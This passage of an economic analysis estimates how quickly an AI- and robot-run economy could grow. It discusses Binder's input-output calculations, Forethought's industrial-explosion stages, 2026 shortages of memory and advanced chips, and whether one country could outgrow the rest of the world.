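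Builders spend money on a project gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. A six-month wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. With waits of two years for buildings and half a year for equipment, the rate before other deductions would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

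For consumption, Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs present against future consumption. Growth is then

(g − ρ)/η,

where g is the rate with full reinvestment, ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to them. Values of roughly 0.1 for ρ and 1.5 for η reproduce the published results. Owners then reinvest a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment.

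Starting from 0.59, output doubles every 28 months if owners reinvest half. An August 2026 essay by Binder gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for the same reinvestment. That would require output to double every 10 months with full reinvestment, so the essay seems to leave out most of the deductions.

### Other rich countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39, and France the highest credible one, 0.68, so doubling times run from 1.0 to 1.8 years. The average is 0.54, the same as the American figure from these tables. Britain and Ireland have higher rates, 0.92 and 1.14, but Binder sets them aside because Britain's capital data are faulty and multinationals book their profits in Ireland.

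French and German factories use broadly similar methods, so much of the gap between them probably comes from how statisticians measure capital. An error of that size would change the American doubling time by several months, but it would not bring growth close to 10 percent. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

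### Why the first doubling is slow

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy today is very different:

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at the fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
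| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Binder modelled the change with a simplified table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner chooses where to put new capital, people consume as much as they do now, and the balance of foreign trade stays the same. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes little of them at first. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow because it is already large and power stations need a great deal of capital. The next table shows how many years energy output takes to grow if new plants start operating immediately.

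| | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If the building delay is half a year and half of output is saved, the first doubling at emergency hours takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If the delay is a year and 30 percent is saved, the first takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent hardly helps, because machine builders and construction firms cannot yet turn the extra saving into equipment. Converting existing buildings and machines to new uses gains a few months at most, because most are houses, shops and offices or make things people need.

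Doubling in 4.3 years means growing about 17 percent a year. China doubled its electricity output in the five years from 2002 to 2007, with human workers. So a fully automated economy would at first expand its power supply only a little faster than China did. It would pull far ahead during the second doubling, when China's growth slowed.

The model measures time from the point when AI and robots can do every job, and it assumes that investors react immediately. The first doubling would take longer if they reacted more slowly, and less time if any shift towards machinery and robots had begun before that point.

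### Changing the production methods

A fully automated economy would have no reason to keep using the methods of 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder allows the methods to change, but only to ones that already exist or that industry used in the past. Firms with no human workers don't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. With the shortest building times Binder thinks feasible, these changes raise the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

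Three further changes bring the rate to 1.28:

- running every plant more like the best ones
- making cheaper machines that wear out sooner
- using more robots and less specialised equipment

Cheap machines make sense in an economy that doubles every year. Making a machine last thirty years would add little, because by then the economy would be about a billion times larger.

Old production methods could help too. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage when the workers are cheap robots. Binder found 97 industries with products similar enough to compare across tables from 1947 to 2017, and had the model use the cheapest method from any of five years. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a rate of 1.7 to 1.8.

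Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months before subtracting consumption. The 0.88 figure has the best support. Some of the higher figures rely on guesses by the AI model Claude about how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, with no measurements behind them. Binder did not recalculate how fast the new methods would use up oil and ore.

### AI-directed workers before robot factories

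Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect growth to speed up before robots can do everything. In the first of three stages, AI does the planning and people do the physical work, perhaps wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, extremely small machines build things much faster than factories can.

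Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance would double what each worker produces, better organisation would triple what firms produce, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Those office workers would be surplus labour in Lewis's sense, because AI would already be doing their old jobs.

The tenfold estimate looks too high. The tripling comes from raising the average firm to the level of the best, but Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between plants to things AI could fix, such as management. The rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. On his figures, the gain would be little more than a tenth.

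The extra workers would also have to share the existing machines. In the sample economy, doubling labour without adding capital raises output by about half. With both corrections, output would roughly triple in the first stage. Over ten years, that is growth of about 12 percent a year, slightly faster than East Asia's.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates that robots and their factories could double about once a year. One method uses the value that US manufacturers add each year, about 48 cents for each dollar of plant and equipment, which suggests a doubling in about two years. Running factories at night and managing them better with AI might halve that time. The other method compares the price of a robot, about $100,000, with the $240,000 of work it could do in a year, then allows for the time and expense of building new factories.

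The agreement with Binder's result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. They also assume that all output is reinvested. In a reply to readers of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of them pointed out that people consume about 80 percent of output today. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and growth would be about 15 percent a year.

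Another reader argued that energy also limits the speed of growth, because a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used in making it. If all the energy from panels went into making more of them, their number could double in eight months to almost three years. This limit applies to present technology, and other readers noted that some plants double in days on sunlight alone.

### Machines that only one firm makes

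A table in dollars treats an industry's products as interchangeable. Suppose the machinery industry makes a hundred kinds of machine, and one kind comes from a single firm that can expand only 20 percent a year. Every factory that needs that machine can then expand only 20 percent a year, even though the industry as a whole could double according to the table.

Chip making may be such a case. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. A plant that uses them costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. One reader of Binder's study thought chips might become the main limit on growth by the fourth doubling, if not in the first.

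In reply, djbinder wrote that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that starting more plants can compensate for long building times. But he had not studied the question in detail and conceded that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector".

The small share of chips in total capital is a weak reply, because in Chenery and Strout's model imported equipment was only a quarter of investment, yet a shortage of it held up the rest. Binder's second point is stronger. His rates describe an economy that has had time to enlarge every industry, including ASML's, so a shortage of lithography machines would lengthen the transition without changing the rate that follows.

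Using older chips is another way around the shortage. If they could do the same work at ten times the cost, the rate would fall less than in Binder's high-cost case, where it drops to 0.46 because robots also cost ten times as much.

The calculation also treats imported parts as if American plants had made them by American methods. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, so the American figures may leave out some of the equipment needed to make those chips.

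### Average plants and new ones

The tables describe what the average plant used in 2017, but growth depends on what the next plant will need. The next plant may be better than average, because it can copy the best existing one, or worse, if the good sites are already taken.

The capital figures may also understate how much capital new capacity requires. They count an old machine at its depreciated value, but a press that has lost half its value may still stamp as many parts as a new one. If the equipment now in place had lost a third of its value and none of its output, new plants would need 50 percent more capital than the tables show, and the rate would drop from 0.59 to about 0.4.

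Long projects raise a similar difficulty. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* cited average times for opening a mine: more than a decade to explore the deposit and show that it is worth mining, almost two years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. An author replied by asking how much of this was bureaucracy. He added that a three-year building time does not rule out yearly doubling, because miners could increase the number of mines eightfold every three years.

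The arithmetic is correct, but miners would then need seven mines under construction for every one in operation. They would also have to find the deposits and order the equipment years before anyone needed the ore. Binder accounts for such waiting in his delays, but his waits are much shorter.

He leaves out the time customers spend in a queue. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers now wait years for one. Leaving out the queue is reasonable in the long run, because transformer makers would expand until it disappeared, but during the first doubling it would be part of the delay.

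### How much depends on full automation

Binder agrees that automation is the crucial assumption. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen. The fastest-growing economy would consist mostly of mining, power, construction and manufacturing, so the calculation requires robots that can do nearly everything in those industries, but it does not require AI to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

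Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers released from the other 19 could move to that one, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would take about five years if output doubled every 14 months, and more than nine if it doubled every 26. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

If people still had to do one task in five, labour would run short after a fivefold increase in output. Growth would then slow towards the growth rate of the human workforce, unless automation advanced further. The argument assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to move to where the work is.

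The calculation cannot show whether or when robots will reach this level. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A forum user who reposted the interview commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Where the difference from East Asia comes from

Turning the sample economy into Binder's takes a few steps. The rates below assume that 5 percent of capital wears out each year and that productivity does not improve.

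| | Capital-output ratio | Share of output invested | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and their number grows 3% a year | 2.5, rising to 4.4 | 35% | 0.03 in the long run |
| Robots do the work at Binder's prices | 2.6 | 35% | 0.085 |
| Owners also invest more | 2.6 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Output also needs less capital | 1.56 | 58% | 0.32 |
| Owners invest everything | 1.56 | 100% | 0.59 |

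Labour that factories can make is the most important difference, because without it the others would raise growth only for a time.

Reinvesting a larger share of output then doubles the rate. Today's rich countries invest about a fifth of their output and use most of that to replace what wears out. China invested 45 percent in 2009, not far below the 58 percent in the table. At 45 percent, with robots and a capital-output ratio of 2.6, the rate would be about 0.12.

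Most of the remaining gap between China's rate and Binder's rate of 0.32 comes from Binder's economy needing less capital per unit of output, because its plants run day and night and it builds few houses, shops or offices. This step is also the least certain, since a low-carbon power supply or more expensive new plants would raise the capital-output ratio again.

None of these steps requires an outside economy. With robots at Binder's prices and the same 35 percent investment rate, the sample economy would grow about 9 percent a year, close to the East Asian rate, without buying machines or copying methods from abroad.

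## Estimating when an AI-directed sector stops being small

An AI-directed sector might be able to grow without an outside economy, but it would start with one. The human economy would sell it machines, electricity and ore, lend it money, and buy its software and designs. While the sector was small, it could order far more machine tools each year without raising their price much, as Korea did in the 1970s. The value of this help depends on how long it lasts.

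### How fast a sector's share grows

Suppose the sector produces 1 percent of world output, so the ratio of its output to the human economy's is 1 to 99. If the sector doubles every year and the human economy grows 3 percent, that ratio rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or 1.94, each year. For the sector to reach 10 percent of world output, the ratio has to rise elevenfold, to 1 to 9, which takes 3.6 years. For it to reach half, the ratio has to rise 99-fold, which takes 6.9 years.

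In symbols, the time to go from share s₀ to share s₁ is

t = ln[(s₁/(1 − s₁)) ÷ (s₀/(1 − s₀))] / ln[(1 + a)/(1 + h)],

where a is the sector's yearly growth and h is growth in the rest of the economy. The table keeps h at 3 percent.

| Growth of the sector | From 1% to 10% of output | From 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% a year, China's official average | 37 years | 71 years |
| 30% a year | 10.3 years | 19.7 years |
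| Doubling every year | 3.6 years | 6.9 years |

An economy that starts at 1 percent of world output and grows as fast as China did can stay below a tenth for a whole catch-up boom. A sector that starts at the same size and doubles every year reaches a tenth in less than four years. Starting at 0.1 percent instead adds only three and a half years at that pace, or ten years at 30 percent annual growth.

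World output could grow at the East Asian rate of 9.5 percent a year while the economy outside the AI-directed sector was still large. If the sector doubles every year, world growth reaches that rate when the sector's share of output is just under 7 percent, about three years after it was 1 percent. The human economy is then still 14 times as large as the sector. If the sector grows 30 percent a year from the same starting share, world growth takes about 15 years to reach 9.5 percent, and by then the sector produces a quarter of all output.

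These times assume constant prices. If the sector's products became 20 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else, its share of spending would take 5.4 years to reach 10 percent and 10.4 years to reach half, even if its physical output doubled every year. Its need for copper and electricity would still grow as fast as before, so its share of GDP would be a late indicator of its size.

### A sector fed by the human economy

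The formula takes the starting share as given. Binder uses a simple model to show how a sector could start from nothing with outside help. The human economy stays the same size and hands over a fixed fraction f of its output Y each year as new capital. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows by

gK + fY

a year, where g is its self-reproduction growth rate. After t years, K equals (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1). Total output has doubled when the sector produces as much as the human economy, which takes

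T = ln(1 + gv/f)/g

years if both have the same capital-output ratio v.

Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if f is 13 percent, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 percent. Using the growth rate of 0.61 from *The AI Industrial Explosion* and a capital-output ratio of 3 gives similar times of 4.4 and 12.3 years. Changing the ratio to 2.5 or 4 changes either time by at most half a year.

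The table also shows a slower case, with Binder's rate of 0.45 after allowing for robots, costlier mining and building delays.

| Share of human output handed over | Years to 10% of total output, g = 0.61 | Years to half | Years to 10%, g = 0.45 | Years to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 8.7 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 16.0 |

The 13 percent figure is roughly everything the United States invests in buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder calls it an upper bound. A human economy contributing that much could not stay the same size, because nothing would be left to replace worn-out houses and machines. A sustained contribution of one percent is more realistic, and it delays the point of equality by only about four years.

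The human economy's contribution matters mainly at the start. In this model, the share of the sector's new capital that the human economy supplies is e^(−gt), whatever the value of f. With g at 0.61, that share falls to half after 14 months and to a tenth after 3.8 years. If f is 0.1 percent, the sector by then produces only about half a percent of total output but makes nine-tenths of its own new capital.

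The model treats all output as interchangeable, so a dollar's worth of haircuts is as useful as a dollar's worth of transformers. A real sector could not become independent so neatly, because it would need particular goods and would strain the suppliers of some of them long before others.

### Outgrowing one supplier at a time

A sector can be a small part of the economy but a large part of a single market if it uses that market's product heavily, as China did with metals. A sector that produces 1 percent of output uses half the supply of any good that it uses a hundred times as intensively as the rest of the economy.

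Binder's figures for the fastest-growing mix of industries give a rough idea of the order in which shortages would arrive. Machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output in that mix and 1.1 percent of American output today. If the AI-directed sector needed goods in the proportions of the fastest-growing mix, and the human economy needed them in today's American proportions, the sector would need as much machinery as the human economy when it produced only 6 percent of total output.

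| Industry | Sector's share of total output when it needs half the industry's products | Years from 1%, doubling yearly | Years from 1%, growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 6% | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Primary metals | 8% | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| Electronics | 15% | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Construction | 19% | 4.8 | 13.6 |

Trouble can begin well before the sector takes half. If machine builders raise output 20 percent a year and the sector's orders double, the sector takes the entire increase once it buys a fifth of all machinery. After that, other customers have to buy less. In general, the sector absorbs all the growth in an input when its share of that input reaches

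growth of supply ÷ growth of the sector's demand.

In this example, a sector with 1 percent of output already needs about 14 percent of the machinery, and that share reaches a fifth eight months later. But if machine builders could also double their output every year, the sector would never crowd out other buyers, however large its share became.

### Memory and advanced chips in 2026

AI data-centre construction is the nearest present equivalent of an AI-directed sector. It is only a proxy, because people still run most of it, from the chip factories to the building sites. It also uses far more chips, and far less heavy machinery, than a sector that built mines and robot factories would. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* puts 2026 capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, at more than $1 trillion. Even if all of that is for AI, it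 is a little under 1 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

AI's share of some inputs is much larger. An AI chip needs a logic chip to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips, which also go into phones and computers.

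Packaging was the first of these to run short, in late 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of that year and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The shortage eased, although the four designers still took 80 to 85 percent of the supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Memory then became the bottleneck. High-bandwidth memory is a stacked form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and the same companies make both. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year surge* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high. Evertiq's *DRAM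 revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts the quarter's revenue at more than $192 billion.

Supply hardly responded to that price rise, although the shipment figure may understate the response. TrendForce (2025) reported that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When factories switch to high-bandwidth memory, they ship fewer gigabytes from the same capacity, and the average price rises because the product is more expensive.

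AI's share of memory depends heavily on the definition. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that data centres will take about 70 percent of world memory output in 2026, but that includes data centres doing ordinary work. The 2025 TrendForce report put AI's use at nearly 20 percent of DRAM capacity, but that estimate predates most of the year's orders and focused mainly on specialised memory. The true figure probably lies between the two.

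A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS. It reports forecasts of memory shortages until at least 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. A small buyer would have no reason to do this, because it could order more at the going price.

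AI companies are also becoming the main customers for the most advanced logic chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Meta are all moving their AI designs to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that TSMC was unprepared for them all to move so suddenly. AI's share of 3-nanometre output is just under 60 percent in 2026 and should reach 86 percent in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's 12 percent, because Epoch covers a wider range of advanced chips and counts only four designers' AI processors.

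TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometre wafers was 160,000 to 175,000 a month in the second quarter of 2026, too little to meet demand, and prices looked likely to rise 15 percent in the second half of the year (TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026)). In October the company announced another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, which will not start volume production until the first half of 2028 (Zhang's *台积电法说会*, an account of its earnings call). A second factory in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027.

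Meanwhile, phone makers are giving up capacity, partly because expensive memory has weakened phone sales. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers used for phones would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. AI companies can gain only a limited amount by taking other customers' capacity. Raising their share of output from 60 to 86 percent gives them 43 percent more chips without any new factory. Raising it from 86 to 100 percent would give them only another 16 percent, and after that their supply could grow only as fast as TSMC's capacity.

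In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies, medical-device makers and retailers asked the government to act on the memory shortage, CSIS reports. American export controls had already closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before the closure, and the four American designers then took nearly all the world's supply.

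### Power equipment and finance

Electricity would take longer than chips to become a problem, because data centres start with a much smaller share of a country's power than of its advanced memory. Suppose data centres use 2 percent of a country's electricity, their use grows 40 percent a year, and supply grows 3 percent. They would take about a quarter of the new supply in the first year and all of it four and a half years later, when they use 7.5 percent of the total.

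A company can build its own power station, but it still needs turbines and transformers from the same manufacturers as everyone else. The years-long queue for transformers shows that total orders exceed capacity. Data centres are not the only cause, since power companies also need transformers to replace old ones and extend their grids.

The buildout still takes a smaller share of the world's finance than of any other input. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or about $30 trillion a year, so a buildout of $1 trillion a year would take around 3 percent. Its share of the growth in investment is much larger. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98 percent in 2026, which would add about $500 billion if it brings their total to $1 trillion. If world investment grows 5 percent a year in money terms, these companies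 would account for about a third of the increase.

Much of the extra money pays for higher prices. TrendForce puts memory at 47 percent of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, while Deloitte puts it at about 30 percent of data-centre investment. If all memory cost 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, the 98 percent rise in spending would buy only 26 percent more equipment using TrendForce's share, or 52 percent more using Deloitte's. This calculation is rough because it applies one quarter's DRAM prices to a whole year's purchases of all memory, but it suggests that the physical buildout is growing much more slowly than spending.

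TrendForce forecasts that total spending will rise another 50 percent in 2027 and that memory's share will rise to 68 percent. Spending on everything else would then fall by about 9 percent. Deloitte expects memory's share to be only 36 percent, which, with the same growth in total spending, would leave 37 percent more for everything else.

### Which measure to use

The easiest way to judge whether a buyer is still small is to look at the share of output it buys. Two other measures are its share of the growth in supply and its effect on the price. The three measures give different results for the chip industry.

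| Input | AI's share of output | Growth in supply | Price or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 80–85% at the end of 2025 | Almost 90% during 2025 | Shortage eased |
| 3-nanometre chips | Just under 60% in 2026 | Further factories due in 2027 and 2028 | 15% price rise expected in half a year |
| DRAM | 20–70% in 2026, depending on definition | About 4% in a year | About 4.5 times the price a year earlier |

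A sector's effect on prices is the best measure of whether it is still small, because the advantage of being small is that its own orders don't raise prices. AI's share of orders appears to be largest in packaging, where the shortage has eased. Its share of DRAM orders may be lower, but the DRAM shortage is costing it far more.

Share of output still indicates how much room a buyer has left to grow. A buyer with 20 percent of a market could in principle grow fivefold by outbidding everyone else, while a buyer with 70 percent could grow by only 43 percent. Share of growth is the better early warning because it shows when the buyer has to start outbidding others, though neither measure shows what the extra supply will cost.

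Prices are also an imperfect measure, because they can rise when suppliers hold back, and three companies make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply from the largest ones to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. If so, the price overstates how hard it is to make memory. But the buyer's own orders still affect the price, so the buyer has lost the advantage of being small.

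Prices can also lag behind a shortage. Han describes a shortage that worsened in late 2026 even as price rises slowed. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecast increases of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter. EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* gave 58 to 63 percent for ordinary DRAM in the second quarter. Suppliers who ration by making buyers wait may hardly raise prices at all. Delivery times should therefore count alongside prices, since a waiting list of several years shows as clearly as a quadrupled price that the sector is no longer small.

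By this measure, the AI buildout stopped being small in the memory market while its spending was still less than 1 percent of world output. It can become small again in a market if supply catches up, as packaging capacity nearly did in 2025. But suppliers would have little time to catch up with a sector that doubled every year. If a memory factory took three years to build, the sector would need eight times as much memory when the factory opened as when construction began.

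### When one country leads

An AI-directed sector in one country could trade with the rest of the world as well as with its own country's human economy. This would delay the point at which the sector stops being small, but not by much. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If an American sector with 1 percent of the country's output doubled every year, it would reach 10 percent of world output after 5.7 years and half after 9.0 years. That is only about two years later than if it had started with 1 percent of world output. With growth of 30 percent a year, the delay would be six years.

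Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether one country could eventually produce almost everything. It starts from the idea that growth would keep accelerating after full automation, because more output would pay for more AI and robots, which would add labour and improve technology. A larger economy would then always grow faster than a smaller one, so its lead would widen.

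Countries that trade freely grow as one bloc, so a country with 25 percent of world output could not pull away if the other 75 percent traded among themselves. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

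The threshold of one half depends on everyone having the same technology and willingness to invest. A smaller country could outgrow a larger one by reinvesting more or automating sooner. If a country with 25 percent of world output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew 30 percent a year, its share would pass half in 2.6 years.

However, no country can make everything it needs. In Forethought's example, America would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, and argues that a fast-growing country could accept this because the loss would be brief. That holds if output doubles every year, because the country would recover in 19 months. At 10 percent growth, recovery would take eleven and a half years. A gradual separation would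 reduce output less, and Forethought thinks it is more likely.

Forethought's main doubt is that countries behind the leader in AI could catch up by copying, as Japan and China did. To stop them, the leader's government would have to prevent its own companies from selling AI services, robots and chips abroad, although those sales would make the country richer. Forethought thinks this would take a determined national effort, or an alliance that extended the existing export controls on chips. Copying would be slower if the followers had much weaker AI, because a product might be obsolete by the time their engineers learned to copy it.

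Companies would have strong reasons to share the technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and ore are outside the United States, so American companies would earn more by using their AI to direct production in, for example, Germany than by waiting for new factories at home. Forethought expects that much of the first generation of advanced robots would then be built abroad and would build the next generation there. In that case, the AI-directed sector would spread across the world economy early, and the leading country's foreign suppliers would become part of the expansion.

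A country that outgrew the rest of the world would no longer have a large outside economy to trade with. With 70 percent of world output, it would be more than twice as large as all its trading partners combined. It would have to make most of its own machines, and its orders for foreign machines would raise their price.
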